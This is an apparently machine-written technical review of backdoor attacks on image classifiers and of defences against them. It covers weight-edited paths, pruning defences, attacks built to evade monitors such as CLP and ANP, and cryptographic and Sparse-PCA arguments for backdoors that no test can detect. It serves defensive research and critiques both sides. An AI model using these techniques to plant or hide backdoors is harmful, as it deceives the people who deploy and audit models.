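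Yet Cao and colleagues report that DFBA survives fine-pruning. They describe pruning a middle layer, such as the last fully connected layer before the output. On handwritten digits, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed high as they removed more neurons. In a second test, the backdoor still worked after they pruned until accuracy had fallen by up to 5% and then retrained on the whole training set. Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoor weakened in both tests. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after fine-pruning was 100% for DFBA and 84% for the handcrafted attack.

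The backdoor survived fine-pruning in the digit tests because Cao and colleagues used a version of DFBA adapted to this defence, in which clean images also activate the backdoor path. Fine-pruning starts with the neurons that have the smallest outputs on clean images, so it doesn't remove neurons with substantial outputs early. The choice of layer and the amount of pruning don't explain the result. The experiment shows that an attacker can evade fine-pruning by keeping the path active, but it doesn't show that a path that is silent on clean images would survive. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that pruning neurons with small outputs can weaken the unadapted attack.

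Fine-pruning is also unreliable against ordinary poisoning, where the backdoor may share neurons with useful functions. Three groups tested it on 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets backdoors. The attack success rate (ASR) after fine-pruning was 5.34% in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021), 57.13% in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and 71.71% in Xu and Koffas's test. The networks and the amount of clean data differed slightly, but a range this wide suggests that the result depends heavily on how far the defender prunes and retrains.

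### Neurons that amplify too much

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no images. It looks for the neurons that can most magnify differences between inputs, because some neurons must do this for a small trigger to cause a large change in the output.

For a fully connected neuron with a list of weights w, two inputs h and h′ always satisfy

|w·h − w·h′| ≤ length of w × length of (h − h′)

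ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the neuron can magnify a change in its input by at most the length of w. This limit, called a Lipschitz constant, is 10 for the path neuron with weights (10, 0, 0) and 0.62 for the same neuron with its original weights of (0.3, −0.5, 0.2). CLP computes a similar limit for each filter in a convolutional layer.

It then compares the neurons within a layer. If μ is the average of their constants and σ is the standard deviation, CLP removes every neuron whose constant exceeds

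μ + u·σ

where the defender chooses u. Suppose a layer has 63 ordinary neurons, with constants that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.2, and one path neuron with a constant of 10. Including the path neuron, the average is 1.14 and the standard deviation is 1.13. With u = 3, the limit is about 4.5, so CLP removes the path neuron and keeps the others.

This is harder in a deep network, because each layer needs to amplify the signal less. If the path neuron's constant is only 1.26, the limit falls to about 1.6 and the neuron stays.

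Cao and colleagues adapted DFBA to CLP by amplifying less in the middle layers and more in the output layer, which CLP doesn't prune. The ASR stayed high on handwritten digits for every value of u they tried. At low values, clean accuracy fell because CLP removed many ordinary neurons. But amplifying more in the output layer requires larger weights there, which a defender who checks that layer is more likely to notice. In the two-pixel example, if the middle neuron multiplies the signal by 1 instead of 10, the output weights have to be ±100 instead of ±10 to have the same effect.

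The version adapted to fine-pruning also survived CLP, with an ASR of 100%. This is surprising because its switch has very large weights and should be an obvious outlier. The layer may have been too small for CLP to detect it. Among n numbers, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average. The small convolutional network for digits has 16 filters in its first layer, so no filter there can be more than about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, however large its weights. If u was higher than that, CLP could not have removed the switch. Cao and colleagues don't state u for this test.

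### Neurons that react to small changes

Wu and Wang look for neurons that cause errors when their weights change slightly. They multiply a neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, so its output becomes

max(0, (1 + δ)·w·h + (1 + ξ)·b)

where h is the list of inputs, and both δ and ξ must stay between −ε and ε. They choose these values for all neurons together to cause as many errors as possible on clean images.

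They first tried this on three ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, one clean and two with backdoors. For the same ε, the backdoored networks made more errors. In most of those errors, the network predicted the target class, even though none of the images had a trigger. The clean network's errors were also concentrated in one class, but less strongly.

Their explanation is that a backdoor neuron is normally quiet, but a suitable perturbation can turn it on even for a clean image.

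Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity to decide what to remove. It gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies the neuron's weights, so 0 removes their contribution and 1 leaves them unchanged. It then searches for the masks that minimise

α · error on clean images + (1 − α) · worst error on clean images after perturbation

The first term protects accuracy, the second lowers the masks of neurons that cause many errors when perturbed, and α sets the balance between them. The defender then removes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold but keeps its bias to avoid losing more accuracy.

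A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP has relatively few numbers to adjust and can work with little data. Wu and Wang tested it on six attacks with 500 clean images, 1% of the training set, and averaged five runs of each. ANP lowered the ASR by an average of 96.44 percentage points and accuracy by 1.47. Fine-pruning lowered the ASR by 76.33 points and accuracy by 2.00. All six backdoors came from training on poisoned data, not from editing weights directly.

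BAN uses the same kind of perturbation to judge the whole model. Xu and colleagues found that the results varied too much between random starting points, so they added a mask over the features, the numbers that enter the final classification layer. For features g and mask m, the search minimises

error using m·g − error using (1 − m)·g + β·(size of m)

BAN separates a small set of features that is enough to classify images correctly from the remaining features, which are not enough. It then perturbs the weights and classifies clean images using only the remaining features. A backdoored model assigns many of these images to the target class.

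The mask could help locate a silent path as well as detect one. The path's last neuron contributes nothing to correct answers on clean images, so the penalty on the mask's size leads the mask to exclude it. But the mask also excludes every other unneeded feature, and BAN doesn't identify which of them carries the backdoor. Across the attacks they tested, Xu and colleagues report a detection rate 9.99% higher than that of BTI-DBF, an earlier method that separates features similarly. They traced some of BTI-DBF's failures to its lack of a size penalty, without which the mask can keep every feature.

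### Neurons that change when the network unlearns

Lin and colleagues find suspicious neurons by training the network in the wrong direction. Starting from the suspect model, they adjust the weights to increase the error on clean images until accuracy is down to about 10%, the level of random guessing with ten classes. They call this clean unlearning. Each neuron's score is the total change in its weights:

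neuron weight change = |w₁′ − w₁| + |w₂′ − w₂| + … + |wₙ′ − wₙ|

where w is a weight before unlearning and w′ the same weight afterwards. A neuron that goes from (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) scores 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8.

To test whether this score is related to backdoors, they also unlearned triggered images, which a real defender wouldn't have. In four poisoning attacks on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, neurons that changed a lot in one unlearning process tended to change a lot in the other. Their explanation is that backdoor neurons respond strongly to the trigger and are easy for unlearning to alter. In the last convolutional layer, the highest average output was 1.71 in a backdoored network and 0.57 in a clean one.

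The method selects the neurons with the highest scores and sets only their most-changed weights to zero, because these neurons may also be needed for the model's normal task. Further training then restores accuracy.

### Why a silent path should escape, and why it didn't

ANP and clean unlearning both rely on gradients, and a silent switch has no gradient on clean images. Unlearning leaves the switch's weights unchanged, so its neuron weight change is zero, and a method that looks for the highest scores would rank it last. A defender could instead list the neurons that don't change at all, but that list would also include ordinary dead neurons.

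ANP has the same problem as BAN. The switch's mask has no gradient unless ANP's random starting perturbation turns the switch on. Without a gradient, the mask stays at 1 and ANP keeps the neuron.

Xu and Koffas tested this by putting a DFBA backdoor into a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and trying four pruning methods, which worked much better than the argument implies. One was reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), which first makes the network unlearn clean images and then looks for the neurons to remove while restoring the network's accuracy.

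| Method | Clean data used | ASR afterwards | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 100% | 88.99% |
| Fine-pruning | 5% of the training set | 0.03% | 86.85% |
| ANP | 1% of the training set | 9.55% | 88.96% |
| CLP | none | 9.57% | 88.96% |
| RNP | 1% of the training set | 0.90% | 88.96% |

All four defenses defeated the attack. A trigger with no effect would still succeed about 10% of the time here, or roughly 1% if images from the target class are excluded. The rates for ANP, CLP and RNP may therefore mean the trigger no longer had any effect.

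The accuracy figures support this reading. ANP, CLP and RNP each lowered accuracy by 0.03 points, a net loss of three images in 10,000. This is as expected if they removed little besides the backdoor path, whose neurons are silent on clean images. The path has only one neuron per layer, so adding or removing it does little damage. Removing a BadNets backdoor from the same kind of network lowered accuracy more, by 1.53 points with ANP and 4.14 with CLP, and CLP still left an ASR of 49.02%.

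The fine-pruning result is harder to interpret because that method also retrains the network. Retraining without pruning left an ASR of 10.10% in the same study, so pruning may not be the reason fine-pruning worked.

Cao and colleagues seem to have tested a different version of DFBA from Xu and Koffas, which would explain why their results appear to contradict these. They report an ASR of 100% after both fine-pruning and CLP, but in their tests on digits they had adapted the attack to each defence. Xu and Koffas used the default settings of the attacks they compared unless they stated otherwise, and they list no special settings for DFBA. The standard form of DFBA is easy to prune, and adapting it makes pruning harder but means the theorems no longer apply.

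This doesn't explain why ANP and RNP found a path that should have had no gradient. One possible reason is that DFBA's equations leave out a ResNet's skip connections and normalisation steps. In such networks, ANP perturbs the scale and shift of the normalisation steps, so it could turn on a middle neuron without going through the switch. If so, ANP might do worse on a plain network with no normalisation, where the equations describe the path more accurately.

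The evidence also comes from only one dataset and one network design. Xu and Koffas left DFBA out of their tests on traffic signs and ImageNet images. The backdoored network started at 88.99% accuracy, compared with 91.33% for Cao and colleagues' ResNet-18.

### Spreading the backdoor over more neurons

Xu and Koffas tested 12 attacks in all, and each failed against at least one method that prunes or retrains the network. To find out why, they measured how strongly each neuron responds to the trigger. For a channel with output f(x), they average the size of the change over a set of clean images:

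trigger-activated change = average length of (f(x) − f(x′))

where x′ is image x with the trigger. A DFBA middle neuron that goes from 0 to 1 has a value of 1, while a neuron unrelated to the trigger has a value near 0. A defender can't use this measure in practice because it requires the trigger. But it showed that the existing attacks concentrated their effect in a few prominent neurons. For all ten attacks in this part of the study, removing those neurons disabled the backdoor and kept accuracy high.

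They then designed an attack called Grond to avoid this weakness. The attacker controls training and uses a faint pattern over the whole image as the trigger. After each pass through the training data, the attacker applies a test like CLP's and replaces the weights of any outliers with average values. Training has to rebuild the backdoor each time, and gradually spreads it across many neurons.

With 5% of the training data poisoned, Grond's attack success rate was 98.04% before any defence, 99.73% after fine-pruning, 94.01% after ANP, 87.89% after CLP and 85.22% after RNP. Even when Xu and Koffas used the real trigger to choose which neurons to remove, clean accuracy fell along with the attack success rate. CLP could remove the backdoor when Grond didn't repeatedly replace outliers, so the faint trigger alone doesn't explain Grond's resistance.

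Grond's training can change any weight in the network, so it is not a sparse edit. An attacker who edits weights directly could spread the signal more simply by splitting DFBA's path into several, as Cao and colleagues suggest. Each path could then amplify less, which would make its neurons harder for CLP to detect. But each added path would take over another neuron in every layer, and on ImageNet a single path already lowered accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Choudhary and colleagues instead cover their edit with random noise, so that the edited weights resemble those of a clean model with the same noise.

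## Can the edit be hidden from every efficient test?

Every test described so far checks for something specific, so an attacker who knows the test can adapt the backdoor to evade it, and the defender can then devise a new test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could end this cycle with a backdoor guaranteed to evade every efficient test, including those nobody has thought of yet.

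### Undetectability as a game

Their definition works like a game between a challenger and a detector. The challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over an honestly trained model or one with a backdoor. The detector examines the model and guesses which it is. Its distinguishing advantage is

advantage = |2 × (chance of a correct guess) − 1|

A detector that flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of honest ones guesses correctly 75% of the time, so its advantage is 0.5, which is also the difference between the two flagging rates. Random guessing has an advantage of 0.

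The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. An efficient detector can't try every possible trigger, because the number of triggers grows much faster than that.

In the weaker, black-box form of the game, the detector can only run the model on inputs it chooses. In the white-box form, it can also read all the weights. White-box undetectability is a very strong requirement. For example, measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so the backdoored model has to be about as accurate as one without a backdoor.

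Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can use digital signatures to backdoor any model so that efficient black-box tests, which only query the model, cannot detect the change. Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model, and the checker treats part of each input as a possible signature. In their example, a bank buys a model that approves loans, and the seller can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, but somebody who reads the weights may notice the checker.

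An attacker can't create this kind of lock just by mislabelling training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that installing a secret rule by training on labelled examples is also a way to learn that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker can repeat the training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's own training fails too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn and both performed at chance when it was hard. The result doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the weights directly, and it concerns recovering the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists.

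### A hidden direction in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also built white-box undetectable backdoors, but only for very simple networks. One of these networks has a single layer of ReLU neurons, whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and never trained. The network averages the neurons' outputs and returns "yes" if the average is above a threshold.

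The attacker changes only how the program draws the random weights. They pick a secret sparse direction s, with length 1, and give the weights extra variance θ along it. A neuron's list of weights is then

g = z + √θ · r · s

where z is ordinary random noise and r is one more random number with variance 1. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the secret direction to the input, so x becomes x + λs.

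Suppose x has length 1 and no component along s. Each neuron's sum then has variance 1, and the average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, the triggered input raises the variance to 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 and the average output to about 1.20, which is above the threshold. A clean network's average output would also rise, to about 0.89, because adding 2s makes the input longer. The hidden variance accounts for less than half of the increase in this example.

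The proof of undetectability assumes that no efficient detector can tell the altered random weights from ordinary ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with cosine activations, assuming that certain problems used in quantum-resistant encryption are hard to solve.

Both white-box backdoors are easy to copy. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference. A bigger limitation is that practical networks don't keep their random starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training.

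### Why a sparse direction is hard to find

The assumption about the random weights is that Sparse PCA detection is hard. In this problem, the detector receives t samples, each a list of d numbers. It has to decide whether all the numbers are independent noise with variance 1, or whether the samples also have extra variance θ along an unknown direction with only k non-zero coordinates.

If the detector knew the direction, it could project every sample onto it and check whether the results had variance 1 or 1 + θ. But the direction is unknown, and with d = 512 and k = 22, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose its non-zero coordinates. Given enough samples, a detector could find the right choice by trying them all, but the search would take far too long.

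Nobody has proved that Sparse PCA detection has no fast solution. The evidence that it has none comes from another problem, planted clique. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people know each other, a group of 50 who all know one another would almost never occur by chance. If somebody secretly adds such a group, an exhaustive search could find it, but no fast method is known for finding a hidden group much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which is 100 here. Researchers have shown that a fast solution to Sparse PCA detection, within certain limits on θ, would give a fast solution to planted clique, which decades of work have not produced.

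This kind of hardness is weaker than what cryptographers usually require. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees only that a detector's advantage tends to zero, not how fast. It therefore sets no limit on the advantage for a network of a particular size.

### From random networks to trained ones

Choudhary and colleagues tried to extend the idea to the kind of image classifiers that people download. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, edits only the fully connected layers, which turn the extracted features into class scores.

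The attacker first computes a faint pattern over the whole image that changes the features along a sparse direction s₁. Adding this pattern changes the input to the first edited layer from x to x + βs₁, where β is the strength of the signal. Clean images should have little or no component along s₁.

Next, the attacker picks some of the layer's neurons at random and edits their incoming weights. The weights into one neuron form a column of the layer's weight matrix. The new column is

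new column = w + η + ξs

Here w is the original column, η is the dither (independent random noise with variance τ² added to each weight), and ξ is a single random number with variance σ² that multiplies the sparse direction s. Each edited neuron gets its own η and ξ.

For example, let s = (0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.8, 0) and ξ = 0.5. The edit adds 0.3 to the second weight and 0.4 to the fifth, plus the dither. A trigger signal of strength β = 2 raises the second input by 1.2 and the fifth by 1.6. The ξs part of the edit then raises the neuron's sum by 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 1, which is ξβ. With ξ = −0.5, it would lower the sum by 1.

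ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the attacker wants neurons whose sums the trigger increases. They pick the neurons with the largest positive values of ξ, and the sparse direction for the next layer has an equal entry for each of them. The attacker edits more neurons than they need so that there are enough positive values to choose from. If 32 neurons get random values of ξ, about 16 will be positive.

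The process continues to the last layer, where each column belongs to a class. The attacker draws a ξ for each class and assigns the largest to the target class. In their experiments, Choudhary and colleagues also assigned the most negative values to the classes that already responded most strongly to the signal. If the draws for three classes are 0.9, −0.2 and −0.7 and the signal has strength 10, the target class's score rises by 9 and its strongest competitor's score falls by 7.

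### How much signal gets through

A layer passes on the signal only if ξ has more effect than the dither. Theorem 6.1 of Choudhary and colleagues gives a minimum for the average signal in the next layer. It assumes that the sparse direction has no overlap with the clean features or the original weights, and that each edited neuron is active on a clean input with probability at least c₀, taken over the random dither. With k positive values of ξ, the signal is at least

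β · (c₀ · (sum of the positive ξ) / √k − τ · √(2k/π))

The first term is the signal that gets through neurons that are already active. The second is the most that the dither can take away on average. Since a positive ξ averages σ√(2/π), we can simplify the bound to

β · √(2k/π) · (c₀σ − τ)

With k = 16, c₀ = 0.5, τ = 0.01 and σ = 0.03, this comes to about 0.016β, so a signal of 10 is only guaranteed to produce at least 0.16 in the next layer. The actual signal could be larger, because the bound ignores neurons that the trigger turns on. But the formula gives no guarantee unless σ is larger than τ/c₀, and the attacker needs σ to be large for the signal to survive but small to hide the edit.

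### Turning a detector into a solver

The proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a clean reference model, which is the original with the same kind of dither but no ξs. The two differ only in whether the noise on the edited columns has extra variance along s. That is Sparse PCA detection, with

θ = σ² / τ²

The argument is that any good detector could be used to solve Sparse PCA. Suppose somebody has t samples and wants to know whether they are pure noise or have extra variance θ along a hidden direction s. They multiply each sample by τ, add it to one of the original columns, and give the resulting model to the detector. If the samples are pure noise, this model is exactly the clean reference model. If they have the extra variance, the new columns have variance τ² + σ² along s, exactly as in the backdoored model. A detector that can tell the two models apart therefore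 solves the Sparse PCA problem.

Choudhary and colleagues handle several layers by adding the backdoor one layer at a time. With three layers, they start from the clean reference model, then consider models with the backdoor in the first layer, in the first two, and in all three. Each step changes only one layer, so the one-layer argument applies. If no detector gains more than a tiny advantage at any step, its total advantage across the three steps is at most three times that amount, which still tends to zero.

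Each layer's sparse direction depends on the values of ξ in the previous layer, which complicates the argument that the edit can be hidden. Choudhary and colleagues respond that recovering the direction from the earlier weights is itself a hard problem. But a rough guess at the direction may be enough for a detector.

The proof allows the defender to have the original weights. With them, the defender can see which 32 neurons in the first layer changed, because the dither changes them in the clean reference model too. The next layer's sparse direction has 16 equal entries, all among those 32. For each changed column in the next layer, the defender can add up the changes over the 32 inputs and divide by √32. The results have variance τ² in the clean reference model and τ² + σ²/2 in the backdoored model, which is three times as large when θ = 4. The test needs no search and doesn't get harder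 as the network grows. The layer-by-layer argument therefore appears to fail against a defender with the original weights. This test doesn't work against an attack on a single layer.

### Does the guarantee apply to real networks?

The one-layer argument requires θ to be small enough. In the notation of little-o, the condition is

θ = o(k · √(log d / t))

where d is the number of inputs to the layer, k is the number of non-zero coordinates in the direction, and t is the number of edited columns. Consider a layer with 512 inputs and 256 outputs, with 32 edited columns. Taking k as the square root of 512, rounded down, gives 22, and the expression on the right is 22 × √(6.24 / 32), or about 9.7.

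The condition describes what happens as networks grow without limit, when θ has to become a smaller and smaller fraction of the expression. It doesn't set a cutoff for any one network, so it doesn't mean that the backdoor is hidden when θ = 9 and visible when θ = 10.

Even at 9.7, a defender with the original weights could try a simple test first. They subtract the original weights, divide by τ, and add up the squares of all 32 × 512 = 16,384 values. Pure dither gives a total of about 16,384, with a standard deviation of 181. Extra variance of 9.7 in each column raises the average total by about 310, or 1.7 standard deviations. When k is about √d, the logarithm in the condition lets θ grow fast enough for this test to become reliable in very large networks. The condition therefore seems slightly too loose in that case, though a smaller k would avoid the problem.

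Choudhary and colleagues report far larger values of θ in their experiments, between 128 and 1,164 times k. For the ResNet-18, the lowest ratio was 419, so θ was at least 419 × 22, or about 9,200, whereas the expression in the condition is about 17 with ten edited columns. They argue that θ is compatible with the condition because its ratio to k did not systematically increase with the layer's width. But a level ratio isn't enough when the number of edited columns grows with the layer, as it does in their hidden layers.

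At θ = 9,200, the dither hides very little from someone with the original ResNet-18. About 95% of the total squared change to the last layer would lie along a single direction, compared with about 13% for pure dither, and a standard matrix calculation would show this difference. A defender without the original would find detection harder because the trained weights would partly hide the change, but the theorem gives no guarantee at this strength either way.

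The experiments also differed from the simplest form of the attack in how they chose s₁. Choudhary and colleagues used the trigger optimisation to find the direction in which the features change most, then rotated the coordinates so that this direction counted as sparse. They argue that the direction stays unpredictable because different starting points give different results. However, a defender has the same feature extractor and can run the same optimisation, so the hardness of finding a random direction doesn't show that this one is hard to find.

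### Attack success and detection

Choudhary and colleagues tested three networks on three datasets with ten random seeds each. ConvNet is a small convolutional network with two fully connected layers, and ViT is a small vision transformer. ResNet-18 and ViT have only one layer for the attack to edit, so only ConvNet tests whether the signal can pass from layer to layer. The last column shows how often the same trigger produced the target class in the clean reference model.

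| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, clean reference | Accuracy, backdoored | ASR, backdoored | ASR, clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 18.8% |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 29.0% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 0.9% |
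| House numbers | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.4% |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 12.4% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 2.8% |
| Traffic signs | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 1.2% |

The attack was much less reliable on traffic signs, where there are 42 classes besides the target. The attack success rate (ASR) for the ResNet-18 had a standard deviation of 28.7 percentage points across seeds. Choudhary and colleagues point out that an attacker could try several directions and discard the weak ones before editing the model. DFBA was far more reliable on the same dataset and type of network, but its theorems cover far fewer tests.

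They then ran three trigger inversion methods on the backdoored and clean reference models. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, and 0.12 across all three. FeatureRE usually flagged either every model or none, so its result is weak evidence of how well the backdoor was hidden.

These averages slightly overstate how well the detectors did. With only ten models of each kind in each setting, the two flagging rates will differ by chance, and taking the absolute value turns every difference into a positive advantage. A detector that flagged 30% of all models at random would average about 0.16 this way. The totals across all nine settings are less affected by chance. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of 90 backdoored models and 31 of 90 clean ones, so it was no better than guessing. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored models and 15 clean ones, which suggests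 it picked up a weak signal.

### Accuracy as a detector

Judging by the table, checking a model's accuracy is simpler and works better than any of these tests. On CIFAR-10, the clean reference version of the ResNet-18 has an average accuracy of 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between seeds. The backdoored version averages 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If the results follow a bell curve, flagging every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the clean ones, for an advantage of more than 0.9.

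Choudhary and colleagues didn't run this test, so the figure is an inference from their averages. It doesn't formally contradict their theorem, which concerns very large networks, but it shows that white-box undetectability, as Goldwasser and colleagues define it, doesn't hold for this network at this size.

The accuracy test would hardly work on the ViT, where the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 is 0.2 points, or about 20 images in 10,000. Clean models normally vary by at least that much. The defender also has to know what accuracy to expect.

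The attacker could recover some of the accuracy by training further on clean data, but the edited weights would then no longer have the random distribution that the proof assumes.

### Is a model with added noise a fair comparison?

The theorem shows, at most, that a backdoored model is hard to tell from the original model with random noise added. Choudhary and colleagues chose this comparison because nobody knows the distribution of the weights that ordinary training produces. They argue that a sound detector must not flag the noisy model, because that model gives the same answers as the original.

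To support this, they compare the dither with the model's margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. If "cat" scores 8 and "dog" scores 5, the margin is 3, and the answer can't change as long as the dither changes each score by less than 1.5. The noisy and original models gave the same answer on between 97.17% and 99.97% of the test images. In the worst case, ConvNet on CIFAR-10, they disagreed on about 280 of 10,000 images.

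*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that the noisy model's weights don't occur naturally. Whether this matters depends on what the defender has. If the attacker trained the model and never published the original, the defender can't see the dither separately, and it is reasonable to ask whether they can find the hidden direction. Even then, the theorem doesn't rule out a test that distinguishes both the noisy and backdoored models from ordinary trained ones.

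If the original model is public, the comparison is much less useful to the attacker. A defender who subtracts its weights will see unexplained changes in both the backdoored model and the noisy one, and can reject both without deciding which is which. Choudhary and colleagues would count rejecting the noisy model as a false alarm. But a repository could require publishers to explain any changes to a known model, and few honest publishers would have a reason to add random noise to a handful of columns.

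Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof relies on ReLU, while many newer networks use smoother activation functions. This objection applies to the theorem about passing on the signal and to the bound on how much the dither changes the scores. It doesn't apply to the reduction to Sparse PCA, which concerns only the distribution of the weights. In the ViT, the attack edited only the final layer, and its signal didn't have to pass through another ReLU.

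### Using directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues strengthen one of the directions that already separate a trained classifier's classes, instead of adding a random one. Their backdoor is also narrower in purpose, moving images from one chosen source class to one target class.

The attacker adds a linear layer just before the output and trains the network as usual. They then collect the layer's outputs for images from the source class and the target class, and find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The direction perpendicular to this boundary leads from the source class to the target class. To get the secret direction ν, the attacker keeps the largest 10% of its coordinates, sets the rest to zero and scales the result to length 1.

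Next, the attacker multiplies the layer's weights by a matrix chosen to add variance θ along ν. If the weights were independent with variance σ², their new covariance would be

σ² · I + θ · ννᵀ

where I stands for equal variance in every direction. With σ² = 0.0025 and θ = 0.1, for example, the variance along ν would rise from 0.0025 to 0.1025. Because the extra layer is linear at this point, the attacker can combine it with the output layer, so the finished network has its usual design. Finally, they compute a faint trigger that moves source images along ν.

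This avoids the need for dither, but the Sparse PCA proof no longer applies because real weights aren't independent and ν isn't random. A defender who knows the method could estimate ν for each pair of classes by finding the same kind of boundary. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that this wouldn't help because training already creates high variance along many useful directions, so a detector would flag too many clean models. They assume the defender has no clean copy and can't train one. They acknowledge that they have no proof and no definite range of θ for which the backdoor should stay hidden.

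The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, with ten seeds for each pair. The table shows six of these pairs. Many triggers also worked on the clean model, so the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) both with and without the edit.

| Network | Source and target | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored |
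|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | deer to horse (CIFAR-10) | 64% | 90% | 94% | 89% |
| ResNet-18 | background to debris (tissue) | 53% | 85% | 93% | 84% |
| ViT | basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 0% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| ViT | car to truck (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| ViT | fat to background (tissue) | 96% | 100% | 94% | 94% |

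The edit made a large difference for the blood cells, but for cars and trucks it added only 4 percentage points, because the trigger fooled the clean ViT 91% of the time even without the edit.

Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target class for any of the 16 pairs. This is weak evidence for the conjecture, because Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that moves images from every class, while this trigger covers a large area and only has to move images from one. In some cases, the drop in accuracy was again the more obvious clue. Eggen and colleagues call the loss minimal, but the ResNet-18 lost 9 points on one pair of tissue classes. The ViT lost at most 3 points on any pair, so a defender would need another test.

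## Can a backdoor be removed without first finding it?

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor could treat every model as if it had one. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that research should move towards defences like this, which disable backdoors without identifying them.

The simplest method to try is fine-tuning, which means training the delivered model a little further on clean data, in the hope that it loses whatever that data doesn't need. Many users do this anyway to adapt a model to their own task. But training only changes weights that affect the error on the training images, and DFBA's weights are designed to have no effect on clean images, so fine-tuning should leave them unchanged.

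### Why clean images may leave the path alone

At each step, fine-tuning moves a weight against its gradient. For a weight between two neurons, the gradient is a product of three numbers:

gradient = (effect of the receiving neuron's output on the error) × (slope of its ReLU) × (output of the sending neuron)

If any of the three is zero, the weight doesn't change. Cao and colleagues state in Proposition 3 that if no image in the fine-tuning set activates the backdoor path, fine-tuning leaves the parameters of the path's neurons unchanged.

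In the two-pixel example, the switch has weights of 2 and −3 and a bias of −1.9, the middle neuron has a weight of 10, and the output weights are ±10. The clean image (0.8, 0.3) gives the switch a sum of −1.2. ReLU's slope is zero there, so the switch's weights and bias get zero gradient. The output weights also get zero gradient, because the middle neuron outputs zero.

The middle neuron is less straightforward. Its weight from the switch has no gradient, because the switch outputs zero. Its weights from all the other neurons in the previous layer are zero, but those neurons do respond to clean images. The middle neuron's input sum is exactly zero, where ReLU's slope is undefined.

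These weights don't change because common machine learning libraries use a slope of 0 at that point. With a slope of 1, they would start to change. Suppose the model gives the target class a probability of 0.2 on an image of another class. Raising the middle neuron's output then increases the error at a rate of 20 × 0.2 = 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight from a neighbour that outputs 0.5 would go from 0 to −0.02 in one step. Cao and colleagues don't mention this in their proof. The proof relies on the path being silent and independent of other neurons, but a weight of zero can still have a gradient, so the proposition depends on the software's choice of slope.

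In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg noticed that backdoor neurons in poisoned networks get almost no gradient from clean data. They acknowledged that they couldn't rule out weights that fit the clean data well and still contain a backdoor, which is the kind of weights DFBA constructs.

### What the proposition leaves out

Training on a single clean image close to the trigger can disable the backdoor. The image (0.97, 0.01) turns the switch on slightly. If the error again changes at a rate of 4 at the middle neuron, it changes at a rate of 40 at the switch. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on this image lowers the bias from −1.9 to −2.3 and the first weight from 2 to 1.61. The trigger now gives 1.61 − 2.3 = −0.69, so it no longer turns the switch on.

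In practice, each training step averages over a batch of images, which weakens the effect. In a batch of 100, the same image lowers the trigger's signal only from 0.1 to 0.092. A second step lowers it to about 0.084, where it stays because the image no longer turns the switch on. If the image belonged to the target class, training would strengthen the switch instead.

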